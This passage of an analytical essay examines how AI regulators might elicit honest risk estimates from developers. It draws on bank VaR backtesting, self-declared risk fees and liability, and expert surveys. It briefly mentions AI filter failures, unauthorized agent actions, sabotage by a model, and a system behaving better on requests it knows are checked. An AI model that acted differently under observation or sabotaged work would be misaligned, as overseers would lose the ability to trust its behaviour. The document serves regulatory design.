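An innocent explanation is that some banks' models failed when the banks lost money, so Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the yellow zone's boundary. Banks that already had enough exceptions to expect a yellow rating had less to lose from another one. They averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks that could expect to stay green. This comparison is weaker evidence than the equity result, because it rests on only 24 yellow observations and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a worse model. But the link between low equity and exceptions was also stronger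 among the yellow banks, which is harder to explain by bad modelling alone.

The clearest evidence comes from loans, for which some banks estimate each borrower's probability of default. Germany introduced rules in 2007 that let large banks use these estimates to calculate how much capital they had to hold, but supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company in the same year while the estimate affected capital at only one of them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the estimated probability of default was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital. Yet interest rates on those loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were no safer. Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or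 76%.

The banks don't seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, and the understatement was worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. A regulator looking for altered estimates might therefore have found none. Banks had many choices in building a model, and Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods for calculating value at risk.

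### JPMorgan's change of model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on bets about companies' creditworthiness. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated, described the case in a letter to bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). In late 2011, senior managers had told the bank's Chief Investment Office to reduce the risk figure that determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The traders estimated that selling positions would cost $400 million to $516 million. Instead, they bought positions meant to offset the existing ones, and the portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

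The office also adopted a new value-at-risk (VaR) model in January 2012, which put its average VaR for the first quarter at $67 million. Once the size of the loss was clear, JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported.

At the end of February, a different JPMorgan model estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe market stress. A senior risk manager called the result "garbage", but later told the Senate it had proved accurate. Levin asked regulators to give banks less freedom over their models, and to reconsider letting them use one value-at-risk model for regulators and another for managing risk or informing investors. AI developers could similarly give the regulator one estimate and use another for their own decisions, and a regulator could demand to see both.

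### The size of the losses

JPMorgan's portfolio lost as much as $570 million in a single day. Against a value at risk of $129 million, that loss counts as one exception, just as a loss of $130 million would. The Basel Committee said in 1996 that supervisors should worry more about exceptions far above the estimate, but its schedule of multipliers depends only on the number of exceptions.

Large exceptions also tend to occur close together. In Berkowitz and O'Brien's sample, 14 of the 16 fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. One bank's three exceptions exceeded its value at risk by an average of almost six standard deviations of its daily results. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss exceeding value at risk by even one standard deviation would have a probability of 0.04%. After the 2008 crisis, the trade-press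 article *Exceptions to the rule* concluded that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail or get into difficulty.

In May 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The standard it later adopted uses the worst 2.5% of days. Suppose two banks each lose more than $100 million on 10 days out of 1,000. Their losses are identical except on the worst day, when one loses $120 million and the other $2 billion. Both have a value at risk of $100 million, but if the first bank's expected shortfall is $95 million, the second's is about $170 million.

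Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no scoring rule can reward an honest report of expected shortfall on its own, although researchers later found rules that can when the forecaster also reports value at risk. The new standard still counts value-at-risk exceptions, and its capital multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2 as exceptions accumulate. It also tests each trading desk separately, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year can no longer use its model to set capital.

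The Basel Committee lists the 1996 framework as superseded, but countries have been slow to adopt its replacement. Canada and Japan began applying it in 2024. In 2025 the European Union postponed its version until January 2027, and British regulators planned to wait until January 2028 to apply theirs to banks that use their own models. Many large banks were therefore still under the older rules in 2026.

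### What an AI regulator could copy

The fixed schedule of penalties is probably the most useful part of the bank rules. A developer would know the penalty for each miss in advance, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied. After a suspicious run of misses, the developer would have to show that its model was sound. But the penalties would need to be much larger than Basel's, because a multiplier that rises by a third suits errors of 10% to 30%, and estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

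Supervisors can also stop a bank from using its own model, because they have a standard formula to use instead. Nobody has such a formula for AI risk, but outside estimates, such as those from Abaluck's automated evaluators, might replace it.

The German study suggests another check, in which a regulator asks several companies for the probability of the same event, such as a criminal using a particular model in a serious cyberattack, when the answer has consequences for only one of them. If that company kept giving the lowest figure, the regulator would have evidence of bias without waiting for an attack. Plosser and Santos (2018) similarly found, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, that when banks had lent jointly to the same borrower, those with less capital reported lower risk.

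A simpler lesson is to rely less on the firm's own risk estimate. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as leverage ratios, which limit a bank's borrowing without using its risk estimates. The AI equivalent would be a fixed security or testing requirement that applies whatever risk the developer reports.

### How many trials AI can provide

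A yearly forecast of catastrophe can be tested only once a year, while a bank's daily loss forecasts can be tested 250 times. The table below shows how this affects a backtest. In each row, a developer states a 1% chance of some event per period, and the regulator flags the developer if the number of events in a year reaches the cut-off.

| Period | Trials per year | Cut-off | Chance of flagging an honest developer | Chance of flagging if the truth is 2% | Chance of flagging if the truth is 10% |
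|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 event | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Quarter | 4 | 1 event | 4% | 8% | 34% |
| Week | 52 | 2 events | 10% | 28% | 97% |
| Working day | 250 | 5 events | 11% | 56% | Almost 100% |

A year is long enough to expose a tenfold understatement if the events happen weekly, but usually not if they happen quarterly. Thefts of model weights and attacks that kill people are probably too rare for this test. It is more promising for failures of the filters that block dangerous requests, unauthorized actions by AI agents inside the company, and minor security breaches.

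A developer could report something like value at risk. For example, it could state the maximum number of dangerous biology answers that will get past its filters on all but 1% of days. These answers are hard to count. Even though banks mostly value their positions at market prices, JPMorgan's traders overvalued theirs enough to hide $660 million of losses in one quarter. A developer that records only the failures it notices could improve its score by looking less carefully. The regulator could avoid this problem by sending its own disguised test requests every day and counting how many succeed.

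Basel's error rates also assume that exceptions on different days are independent. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters shows how badly that assumption could fail for AI. A single mistake might produce an exception every day for months, and those exceptions would be little evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The Basel Committee allowed for something similar in banking, where one market upheaval can cause many exceptions.

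Frequent model releases would also shorten the record. If a developer replaced its model every 60 working days and the regulator started a new count each time, Basel's method would put the cut-off at two exceptions. A developer with a true rate of 2% would then escape 66% of the time, compared with 44% over 250 days.

### From small losses to catastrophes

Even a long and honest record of small losses is little help in predicting the largest ones. Suppose two banks have the same value at risk, and each loses more than that on exactly 1% of days. If one bank's results follow a bell curve, the loss it exceeds on one day in 10,000 (about once in 40 years of trading) is 1.6 times its value at risk. If the other's follow a common curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the same loss is 4.9 times its value at risk. Both banks average 2.5 exceptions a year, so the backtest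 can't distinguish them.

A good record in calm conditions may not last. Exceptions jumped after 2006, and O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that value-at-risk estimates at several large banks were highly conservative before the crisis but had excessive, clustered exceptions during it.

A bank's large and small losses are both sums of money and often come from the same positions. Filter failures and sabotage by a model have much less in common, so a good record of predicting filter failures is only weak evidence that a developer can predict sabotage, as with forecasts of theft. A bad record would still be a reason to distrust the developer's other estimates.

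## Firms that declare their own risk and pay accordingly

Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to backtest developers' risk estimates. The regulator could instead charge each developer according to the risk it declares, so that declaring a lower risk costs the developer less now but more if a catastrophe happens. Governments have used similar arrangements for land taxes, factory targets and energy networks, and US bank regulators considered one in the 1990s.

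### The fee and the liability

Suppose a developer declares a probability r that a defined event will happen in the coming year. It immediately pays a fee F(r), which rises with r. If the event happens, it also owes L(r), which falls as r rises. A developer that believes the probability is p expects to pay

F(r) + pL(r).

The slope of this cost in r is F′(r) + pL′(r), where F′ and L′ are the slopes of the two schedules. For honesty to be the cheapest choice at every belief, the slope must be zero at r = p, so the schedules have to satisfy

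F′(r) = −rL′(r).

At a declared risk of 1%, for example, declaring a slightly higher risk must reduce the liability by 100 times the amount it adds to the fee, because the developer expects to pay the liability only one time in a hundred. When the condition holds, the slope of the developer's cost is (p − r)L′(r). Since L′ is negative, the cost falls until r reaches p and rises after that.

The simplest fee is proportional to the declared risk, F(r) = cr. Its slope is c, so L′(r) must be −c/r. If a developer that declares 100% owes nothing more, the liability is

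L(r) = −c ln r.

This is the logarithmic scoring rule in another form. Under that rule, a forecaster loses −c ln(1 − r) when nothing happens, which is almost the same as cr when r is small. With c at $10 billion and r at 1%, the two amounts are $100.5 million and $100 million. A regulator can also convert any other strictly proper rule into a fee and a liability. For example, the quadratic rule with a full payment of K becomes a fee of Kr² and a liability of K(1 − 2r).

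The table shows the proportional fee with c set at $10 billion, or $100 million for each percentage point of declared risk. The last column assumes that the developer can pay at most $20 billion after the event.

| Declared risk | Fee | Liability if the event happens | Expected total at a belief of 1% | Expected total if liability stops at $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $69.1 billion | $701 million | $210 million |
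| 0.5% | $50 million | $53.0 billion | $580 million | $250 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $46.1 billion | $561 million | $300 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $39.1 billion | $591 million | $400 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $23.0 billion | $1.23 billion | $1.2 billion |

Without the limit, declaring its true risk of 1% costs the developer $100 million plus an expected $460 million, while declaring 0.1% costs it $10 million plus an expected $691 million. It could also expect to save about $47 million a year by reducing its true risk to 0.9% and declaring that figure.

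### When the liability stops changing

The $20 billion limit reverses the result. Liability reaches $20 billion at a declared risk of about 13.5% and stays there for every lower declaration, because the developer cannot pay more. A developer that believes the risk is 1% therefore expects to pay $200 million in liability whether it declares 1% or almost nothing, but declaring almost nothing saves it the $100 million fee.

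Some developers that believe the risk is above 13.5% would also lie. At a belief of 20%, honesty costs an expected $5.2 billion and declaring nearly zero costs $4 billion. If M is the most a developer can pay, honesty is cheaper only when

p > e^(1 − M/c).

If M is $20 billion and c is $10 billion, this applies to beliefs above 37%. The regulator can lower this threshold by reducing c, but then a lie costs less.

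| Fee per percentage point | Lowest belief that a developer would declare honestly | Effect of declaring 0.1% at a belief of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 37% | Saves $90 million |
| $50 million | 5% | Saves $45 million |
| $30 million | 0.35% | Costs $35 million |
| $10 million | Almost zero | Costs $14 million |

*(The developer can pay at most $20 billion.)*

Under the quadratic version, the developer never owes more than K, so it could always pay if K were $20 billion. But a developer that believed the risk was 1% would lose only $2 million by declaring zero.

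Developers have a reason to be honest only if their liability still varies with the risk they declare. Nobody could collect that liability after human extinction, so only the fee would matter and every developer would do best to declare zero risk.

### When the declaration also decides a launch

A developer's outside stake also pushes its declaration down. If G is again what it loses as its figure rises from 0 to 100%, its best declaration is

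r = pc/(c + G).

If c and G are both $10 billion, the developer declares half the risk it believes there is. A regulator that knew G could make honest declaration the developer's best choice again by raising the liability to −(c + G) ln r. It could also drop the fee and set the liability at −G ln r, since the developer's outside stake already makes a high declaration expensive.

If the regulator blocks every launch with a declared risk above a cut-off, a developer that believes its risk is just above the cut-off would lose the whole launch by declaring honestly, so it has a reason to lie. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the regulator can set the cut-off lower to allow for this. Under the proportional fee, a false declaration costs the developer an expected c[p ln(p/r) − p + r]. Suppose the regulator wants to allow a release worth $1 billion only if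 the developer believes the risk is below 10%. With c at $10 billion, a developer that believes the risk is exactly 10% would lose about $1 billion by declaring 1.6%. If the regulator sets the cut-off at 1.6%, developers that believe the risk is below 10% will declare 1.6% or less and go ahead, while those that believe it is higher would lose more by lying than the release is worth.

The regulator would then make the right decision, even though the risks developers declare would often be false. But it would have to know what the release is worth to the developer, and the developer would have to be able to pay the $41 billion due when it declares a 1.6% risk. The regulator also couldn't tell a developer that believes the risk is 2% from one that believes it is 9%, because both would declare 1.6%.

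### Landowners who set their own tax

In *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed that owners declare the value of their own property for tax. The declarations would be public, and an owner would have to sell to anyone who offered, say, 20% more than the declared value. He called the idea "essentially foolproof". An owner who declared a low value would pay less tax but might have to sell the property for less than it was worth.

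Taiwan used a version of self-assessment from 1954 to 1977, in which the value landowners declared determined both their tax and what the government paid if it took the land. Chang (2012) found that most owners declared less than the market value, mainly because the chance of losing the land was much lower than the tax rate. For example, if the tax is 1% a year and the chance of a compulsory purchase is 0.1%, each extra $100 of declared value costs the owner $1 and returns an expected 10 cents, so the owner does best by declaring as little as possible, whatever the land is worth.

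Both the tax and the compensation changed at a constant rate, so they could not satisfy the truth condition at every value. If a developer's fee and liability also changed at a constant rate, the developer would declare either the lowest or the highest figure allowed.

Harberger's forced sale is harder to exploit, because a low declaration attracts buyers. An AI version might require a developer to sell anyone insurance against the event, priced at 1.2 times the probability it declared. If the developer declared 0.1%, $1 million of coverage would cost $1,200, and a buyer who thought the risk was 1% would expect to gain $8,800. The developer would still need enough money to honour the policies.

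### Soviet factory targets

Soviet factory managers had a reason to understate what they could produce, because a lower target made their bonus easier to earn. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target. Weitzman analysed the bonus formula in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Planners set three rates: β for each unit added to the target, a smaller rate α for each unit produced above the target, and a larger penalty γ for each unit of shortfall.

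Suppose the rates are 1 for β, 0.7 for α and 1.3 for γ, and a factory knows it can produce 100 units. If it sets a target of 100, its bonus is 100. If it sets a target of 80, it earns 80 plus 0.7 for each of the 20 extra units, or 94. If it sets a target of 120, it earns 120 minus 1.3 for each of the 20 missing units, which is also 94.

When output is uncertain, the most profitable target is the one the factory expects to meet with probability

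(γ − β)/(γ − α).

With the rates above, that is 50%. Raising γ to 3.7 would make it 90%, so planners could choose how cautious the targets were. A regulator could use the same formula for events a developer can count, such as security breaches, by asking the developer for a number it is 90% confident of not exceeding.

The formula covers only one period. Weitzman noted that managers might hold back output if planners used good results to set harder targets later, though he thought five-year plans would reduce the problem. Grigoriadis writes in lecture notes that the scheme failed in practice for this reason. Similarly, if an AI regulator responded to a developer's low declared risk by imposing stricter limits the next year, a developer that had become safer would have a reason to hide it.

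### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

Weitzman suggested using the formula for government contracts, where the contractor knows more about future costs than the government does. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, faces the same problem when it decides how much the monopolies that run gas and electricity networks may recover from customers. Under its information quality incentive, a company selected from a menu of deals by forecasting its own spending. A higher forecast brought a larger allowance, but also a smaller share of any savings and a lower upfront payment.

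Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives one of these menus in full. The figures below are the company's reward in £ million when Ofgem's own cost estimate is £100 million.

| Actual spending | Forecast £100m | Forecast £110m | Forecast £120m | Forecast £130m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| £110m | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| £120m | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
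| £130m | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends. The cost of a wrong forecast grows with the square of the error, as under the quadratic scoring rule, but it is small. A company that expects to spend £100 million and forecasts £120 million loses £0.5 million, which it would recover if the inflated forecast persuaded Ofgem to raise its own estimate by a little over £1 million.

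By 2018, companies' forecasts were as much as 23% above their expected spending. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap might reflect genuine savings, but suspected that companies had also inflated their forecasts. In one of its examples, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than it would have earned with an accurate forecast. Ofgem considered a steeper menu that would have raised the difference to £2 million.

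Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop the incentive for its next price controls. Ofgem now raises or lowers a company's allowed return according to its own judgement of the company's business plan, as Northern Gas Networks' *BPI incentives at the RIIO GD3* (2025) describes. Oxera (2025), a consultancy, reports that Ofgem kept this method in its latest decisions. Frontier, another consultancy, takes a more favourable view of the old incentive menu, citing evidence that it led companies to put more effort into their forecasts. Both views could be right, since a company can work hard on a forecast and then add a margin.

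Ofgem could at least compare the company's cost estimate with its own, and it learned the actual cost within a few years. An AI regulator would have neither check on a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

### Banks that named their own maximum loss

The closest precedent for declared risk is the pre-commitment approach, which two Federal Reserve economists developed as an alternative to the Basel Committee's use of banks' own models. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, study a rule under which a bank sets its own capital requirement for trading and pays a known penalty if its losses exceed that amount. The Federal Reserve requested public comment on the idea in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). A bank would name an amount of capital for the next three or six months. If its cumulative losses exceeded that amount, regulators could fine it, raise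 its capital requirement or restrict its trading.

Suppose each dollar of capital costs a bank k per quarter, and the regulator charges a fine of f for each dollar of loss above the commitment. Committing one more dollar costs k for certain and saves f whenever losses exceed the commitment. The bank therefore chooses the level at which

chance of exceeding the commitment = k/f.

If capital costs 2% a quarter and the fine is $2 per dollar, the bank names a loss that it expects to exceed in 1% of quarters. If capital costs 4% and the fine stays the same, it names a smaller loss, which it expects to exceed in 2% of quarters. To get 1% from every bank, a regulator would need to know each bank's cost of capital.

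Ten large banks tested the approach from October 1996 to September 1997. *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) gives their own report of the trial. Before each quarter, every bank told regulators how much capital it was committing. The banks generally committed much less than the Basel rules would have required, and none exceeded its commitment. The banks concluded that the approach was a viable replacement for the existing rules. They also argued that a bank that exceeded its commitment should only have to disclose it, and they ran the trial on that assumption.

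The trial provided almost no evidence about honesty, because none of the ten banks made a loss in any quarter. Parkinson (1998) pointed out in *Commentary* that a bank committing no capital would also have passed. One bank's trading profit was more than five times its commitment in every quarter.

Parkinson, who worked at the Federal Reserve, also explained why regulators had not adopted the idea. The right penalty depended on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators could not observe. Kupiec and O'Brien had themselves accepted that a uniform penalty would not work reliably. Weak banks might ignore the penalty, since a bank that expects to fail has little reason to fear a later fine. As a compromise, Parkinson suggested letting a bank commit less than the Basel rules required, subject to a minimum, but returning it to a stricter version of those rules if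 it lost more than it had committed.

Two other difficulties would carry over to AI. The Federal Reserve wanted the power to suspend penalties in a severe market crisis, but asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken their effect. A government that relied on a developer's models might hesitate to bankrupt it after a disaster. The Federal Reserve also recognised that publishing a bank's commitment could affect the amount it chose, because a large commitment might make the bank look riskier to investors. A developer that declared a 5% risk of catastrophe would have the same worry.

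### How far AI proposals go

No published AI proposal seems to let a developer's own declaration set both a fee and its liability for a catastrophe. The closest is *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), which concerns ordinary failures. In it, a company that deploys an AI system declares the mix of tasks the system will face, and an auditor tests how often the system fails on that mix. The company could pass more easily by overstating the share of easy tasks, so the regulator compares the declaration with real use and charges a penalty based on the quadratic rule.

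deVadoss proves that no finite penalty makes the company completely honest if a slightly false mixture improves its chance of passing. The benefit of a small lie is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small enough lie always pays. The regulator can only limit the damage. If C is the number of task types, V the value of passing and λ the size of the penalty, the true failure rate can exceed the declared one by at most

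½ × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate) × √(CV/λ).

The limit is one percentage point when there are four task types, failure rates differ by ten percentage points, and the penalty is 100 times the value of passing. Halving the limit requires four times the penalty. deVadoss tests the scheme only on synthetic data.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) use an entry fee to keep unsafe providers out of a market. A provider pays the fee and chooses a licence, which caps its price according to how its model performs on tests. A provider that knows its model is unsafe expects to earn less than the fee, so it stays out.

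This works only if a provider can't combine two unacceptable models into an acceptable one. Suppose a regulator requires 85% accuracy on each of two tasks. One model scores 80% and 100%, and another scores 100% and 80%, so both fail. A provider that picks between them at random for each request scores 90% on both tasks and passes. The scheme also needs tests that reflect the danger, so it could reward a provider for preventing failures that tests can measure, but not for preventing a catastrophe that no test reproduces.

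Other work covers parts of the design. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory fee based on risk, but the developer doesn't set the figure. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers capped liability alongside upfront payments, and leaves the best combination of the two to future work.

A regulator may not need a declaration to make a firm behave carefully. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a regulator can replace a menu of declarations with a single schedule of charges for all firms and get the same conduct. The main reason to ask an AI developer for a declaration would then be to get its risk estimate, which other people could use to decide what to allow.

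### Liability for understating the risk

Under the logarithmic schedule, an honest developer that declares a 1% risk owes $46.1 billion if a catastrophe happens. A regulator could instead charge only for the gap between the declared risk and the risk that investigators later establish. An honest developer would then owe nothing beyond its fee and ordinary damages.

Suppose the fee is again $100 million per percentage point of declared risk, and a developer owes $100 billion for each percentage point by which it understated the risk if the event happens. It can still pay no more than $20 billion. A developer that believes the risk is 1% pays $100 million if it is honest. If it declares zero, it has a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. Honesty is cheapest for any developer that believes the risk is above 0.1%. Under the logarithmic schedule with the same fee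 and limit, that threshold is 37%.

The regulator does not have to wait for a disaster either. If it could establish the true risk behind one in ten declarations each year, a fine of slightly more than $1 billion per percentage point of understatement would be enough to deter it. Understating by 0.9 points would save a developer $90 million in fees, but a one-in-ten chance of a fine above $900 million has an expected cost of more than $90 million. This would work even for the risk of extinction, because the developer would pay the fine before any disaster happened.

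However, this all assumes that someone can establish the true figure. Auditors can do so for frequent failures. In deVadoss's design, they secretly choose a random sample of real requests before the requests arrive, and publish a cryptographic commitment that prevents them from changing the sample later. Because the sample is secret, the AI system can't behave better on the requests they will check. But for biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit. A court or panel of experts might conclude only that the risk was between 0.5% and 5%. A developer that believed the risk was 4% could then declare 0.5% with little fear of a penalty.

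Seeing an event happen also raises a panel's estimate of how likely it was. For example, a panel might have considered risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible beforehand, for an average of about 5%. The event is 100 times as likely under the higher figure, so afterwards the panel should be 99% confident in that figure, and its average rises to 9.9%. Even a panel that reasoned perfectly would then penalise a developer that had honestly declared 5%, so developers that expected this would overstate their risk.

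The panel should instead estimate what the evidence supported on the day of the declaration. To make this easier, a developer could deposit its evidence with the regulator that day. After an event, the panel could assess that file alongside files from developers that had no event, without knowing which was which. Hiding this from the panel would be difficult after a famous disaster, and it would not help if the developer had left important evidence out of its file.

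US securities law already penalises companies that mislead investors about material risks. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but the disclosures are often generic. A company can protect itself with a broad warning that costs it little. A developer that had to declare its risk as a number could protect itself only by declaring a higher one, which would raise its fee.

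### The temptation not to find out

The fee and liability schedules reward a developer for investigating its own risks, as long as it can pay what it owes. Suppose a developer believes its risk is 1%, and a test has a five-in-six chance of lowering that estimate to 0.2% and a one-in-six chance of raising it to 5%. With c at $10 billion, testing lowers the developer's expected cost from $561 million to $453 million, so the test is worth about $107 million to it.

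Liability for understatement does not reward testing in this way if investigators consider only what the developer knew. The developer's average fee is $100 million with or without the test. A developer that intends to declare 1% whatever the test shows is better off not testing, because the test has a one-in-six chance of producing a document that puts the risk at 5%.

Liability already leads companies to bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which cites evidence of this in cyber insurance. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had a similar concern and suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a danger before fixing it.

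A court could also judge a developer by what reasonable testing would have shown. In 1932 a US court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an inexpensive test for dangerous abilities would be liable for the risk the test would have revealed. This approach is less useful for new dangers, because nobody has yet agreed which tests are reasonable.

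Legal protection could be combined with a duty to test. A developer that promptly reported a bad result and raised its declared risk would owe no penalty for its earlier figure, while one that kept quiet would remain liable. Even with this protection, the fee would discourage testing if a developer that didn't test could keep declaring 1%. In the example, finding and declaring a 5% risk would add $400 million a year to the developer's fee.

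## A government insurance fee set by asking experts about one another

A government could charge developers for their risk without letting them choose the figure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, by the independent researcher Cristian Trout, proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme in which a survey of experts determines the fees. Developers would take part in the survey, and the government would pay each respondent according to how their answers compared with everyone else's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used this method, called peer scoring, for its long-run questions. The payments don't depend on whether a disaster happens, so the survey can cover extinction too.

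### The AI Disaster Insurance Program

Trout's scheme would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute, meaning the number of calculations in the training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each run, and the government would cover the damage from specified disasters. A government agency would estimate the cost of each disaster, and its probability would come from the survey. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the experts put its probability at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion.

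For the worst risks, the fee could amount to a ban. If the agency valued 340 million American lives at $10 million each, a 0.01% chance of losing them all would mean a fee of $340 billion.

The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. It might ask how likely a given disaster is within a given period if someone trains a model with a given amount of compute. Only developers that had answered the latest survey could train a new frontier model. Trout expects the survey to cost less than having the agency inspect developers and make its own estimates, and to draw on more private information. Developers could also report the risk they inferred from their secrets without revealing the secrets.

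The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add the most to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, if four developers each gave a project $1 million, its total would come to $16 million, but the government would add nothing to a single $4 million contribution.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment formula Dražen Prelec published in 2004, to reward honest answers. For example, the agency might ask 200 experts whether the probability of a certain disaster is above 0.1%.

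1. Each expert answers yes or no.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will answer yes.
3. The agency works out the actual share for each answer and the average prediction. (It uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root.)
4. Experts earn more if their own answer was more common than predicted, and less if it was rarer.
5. They also earn more if their prediction was accurate.

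The score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share).

The score for the prediction is

s ln(t/s) + (1 − s) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)),

where s is the actual share of yes answers and t is the expert's prediction. This is zero when t equals s and negative otherwise, so experts do best by predicting what they really expect.

The formula works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose all the experts agree beforehand that the evidence about the disaster is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If it is alarming, 60% of them will think the answer is yes, and if it is reassuring, 20% will. An expert who thinks the answer is yes should be 75% sure that the evidence is alarming, and should predict that 50% will answer yes. One who thinks the answer is no should predict 33%. If everyone is honest, the answers score as follows.

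| Evidence | Actual share answering yes | Average prediction for yes | Average prediction for no | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 60% | 43% | 56% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Reassuring | 20% | 36% | 63% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

An expert who thinks the answer is yes expects to score 0.11 by saying so and −0.19 by answering no. One who thinks the answer is no expects to score 0.05 by saying so and −0.28 by answering yes.

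Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a group large enough that one answer hardly changes the shares. It also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, and that those who reach the same answer have the same expectations about how everyone else will answer. Lehmann adds that the formula works only for a fixed list of answers, so an agency that wanted probabilities would have to divide them into bands.

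AI experts probably don't start from the same beliefs. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely after months of discussion. Suppose an expert thinks the answer is yes, but believes that only 10% of the others agree and that they will predict 20% on average because they have heard so much about AI doom. She expects to score −0.69 for answering yes and 0.12 for answering no, so she would do better to lie. An agency could check for this problem using the predictions the survey already collects, but Lehmann found no study that had reported doing so.

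### Respondents who care about the result

The proof also assumes that respondents don't care what anyone does with their answers. Lehmann notes that this excludes, for example, a political adviser who wants to influence a decision, and that such cases need different mechanisms. A developer does care, because a higher estimate of risk means a higher fee. Trout recognises this conflict of interest and proposes several defences.

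One is to pay respondents much more. Suppose the fee for a training run rises by $10 million for every percentage point of the 200 experts who answer yes. A single answer counts for half a point, so a developer that switches from yes to no saves $5 million. In the example above, a developer that believes the answer is yes would lose 0.30 of a unit of score by switching, so honesty is more profitable if each unit is worth more than about $16 million. This is far less than the sums needed to make a developer's own forecast of weight theft honest, because here the developer controls only one answer in 200. The agency could offer this rate to developers and a much lower one to everyone else.

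*Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) proves a similar result for another peer-scoring formula. In its main example, customers report whether a web service was slow, and everyone's refund grows with the number of complaints. The payment needed to make honesty an equilibrium is proportional to the refund and falls as the number of customers rises. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) found conditions under which the same approach works for people who vote on the outcome of a prediction market while holding bets in it.

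Large payments have two limits in Trout's survey. If the agency gave each developer's answer ten times as much weight because developers know more, the payment needed would also rise tenfold, to about $160 million per unit. A developer may also have more at stake than the fee. If a high estimate could alarm investors or persuade a regulator to halt training, a single answer might be worth far more than $5 million. Goel and colleagues assume that incentives change smoothly with the result and report that thresholds lead to different conclusions.

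Another defence is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer would then have no direct reason to understate the risk, and might even overstate it to raise its rivals' fees. If five developers all lowered their answers, each would save $20 million on a training run thanks to the other four. Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would do better to let its rivals pay more. However, the survey would cover the same few companies every year, so each could keep its answers low as long as the fees stayed low, without anyone proposing a deal.

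Leaving out a developer's answer also wastes information if the agency is asking about that developer's models, because the developer knows most about them. If the agency instead asks only about a given amount of compute, a careful developer and a careless one pay the same fee. Trout criticises the US nuclear indemnity scheme for a similar fault, because it charged each plant by its maximum power output and gave operators little reason to take more care.

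Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, so that everyone could expect most answers to be honest. This helps because the truth serum can work even when many respondents lie, as long as everybody knows about the lying. If half of the 200 experts in the example always answered no, a developer that believed the answer was yes would still lose by lying, but only 0.17 of a unit, so the payment needed would rise to about $30 million per unit.

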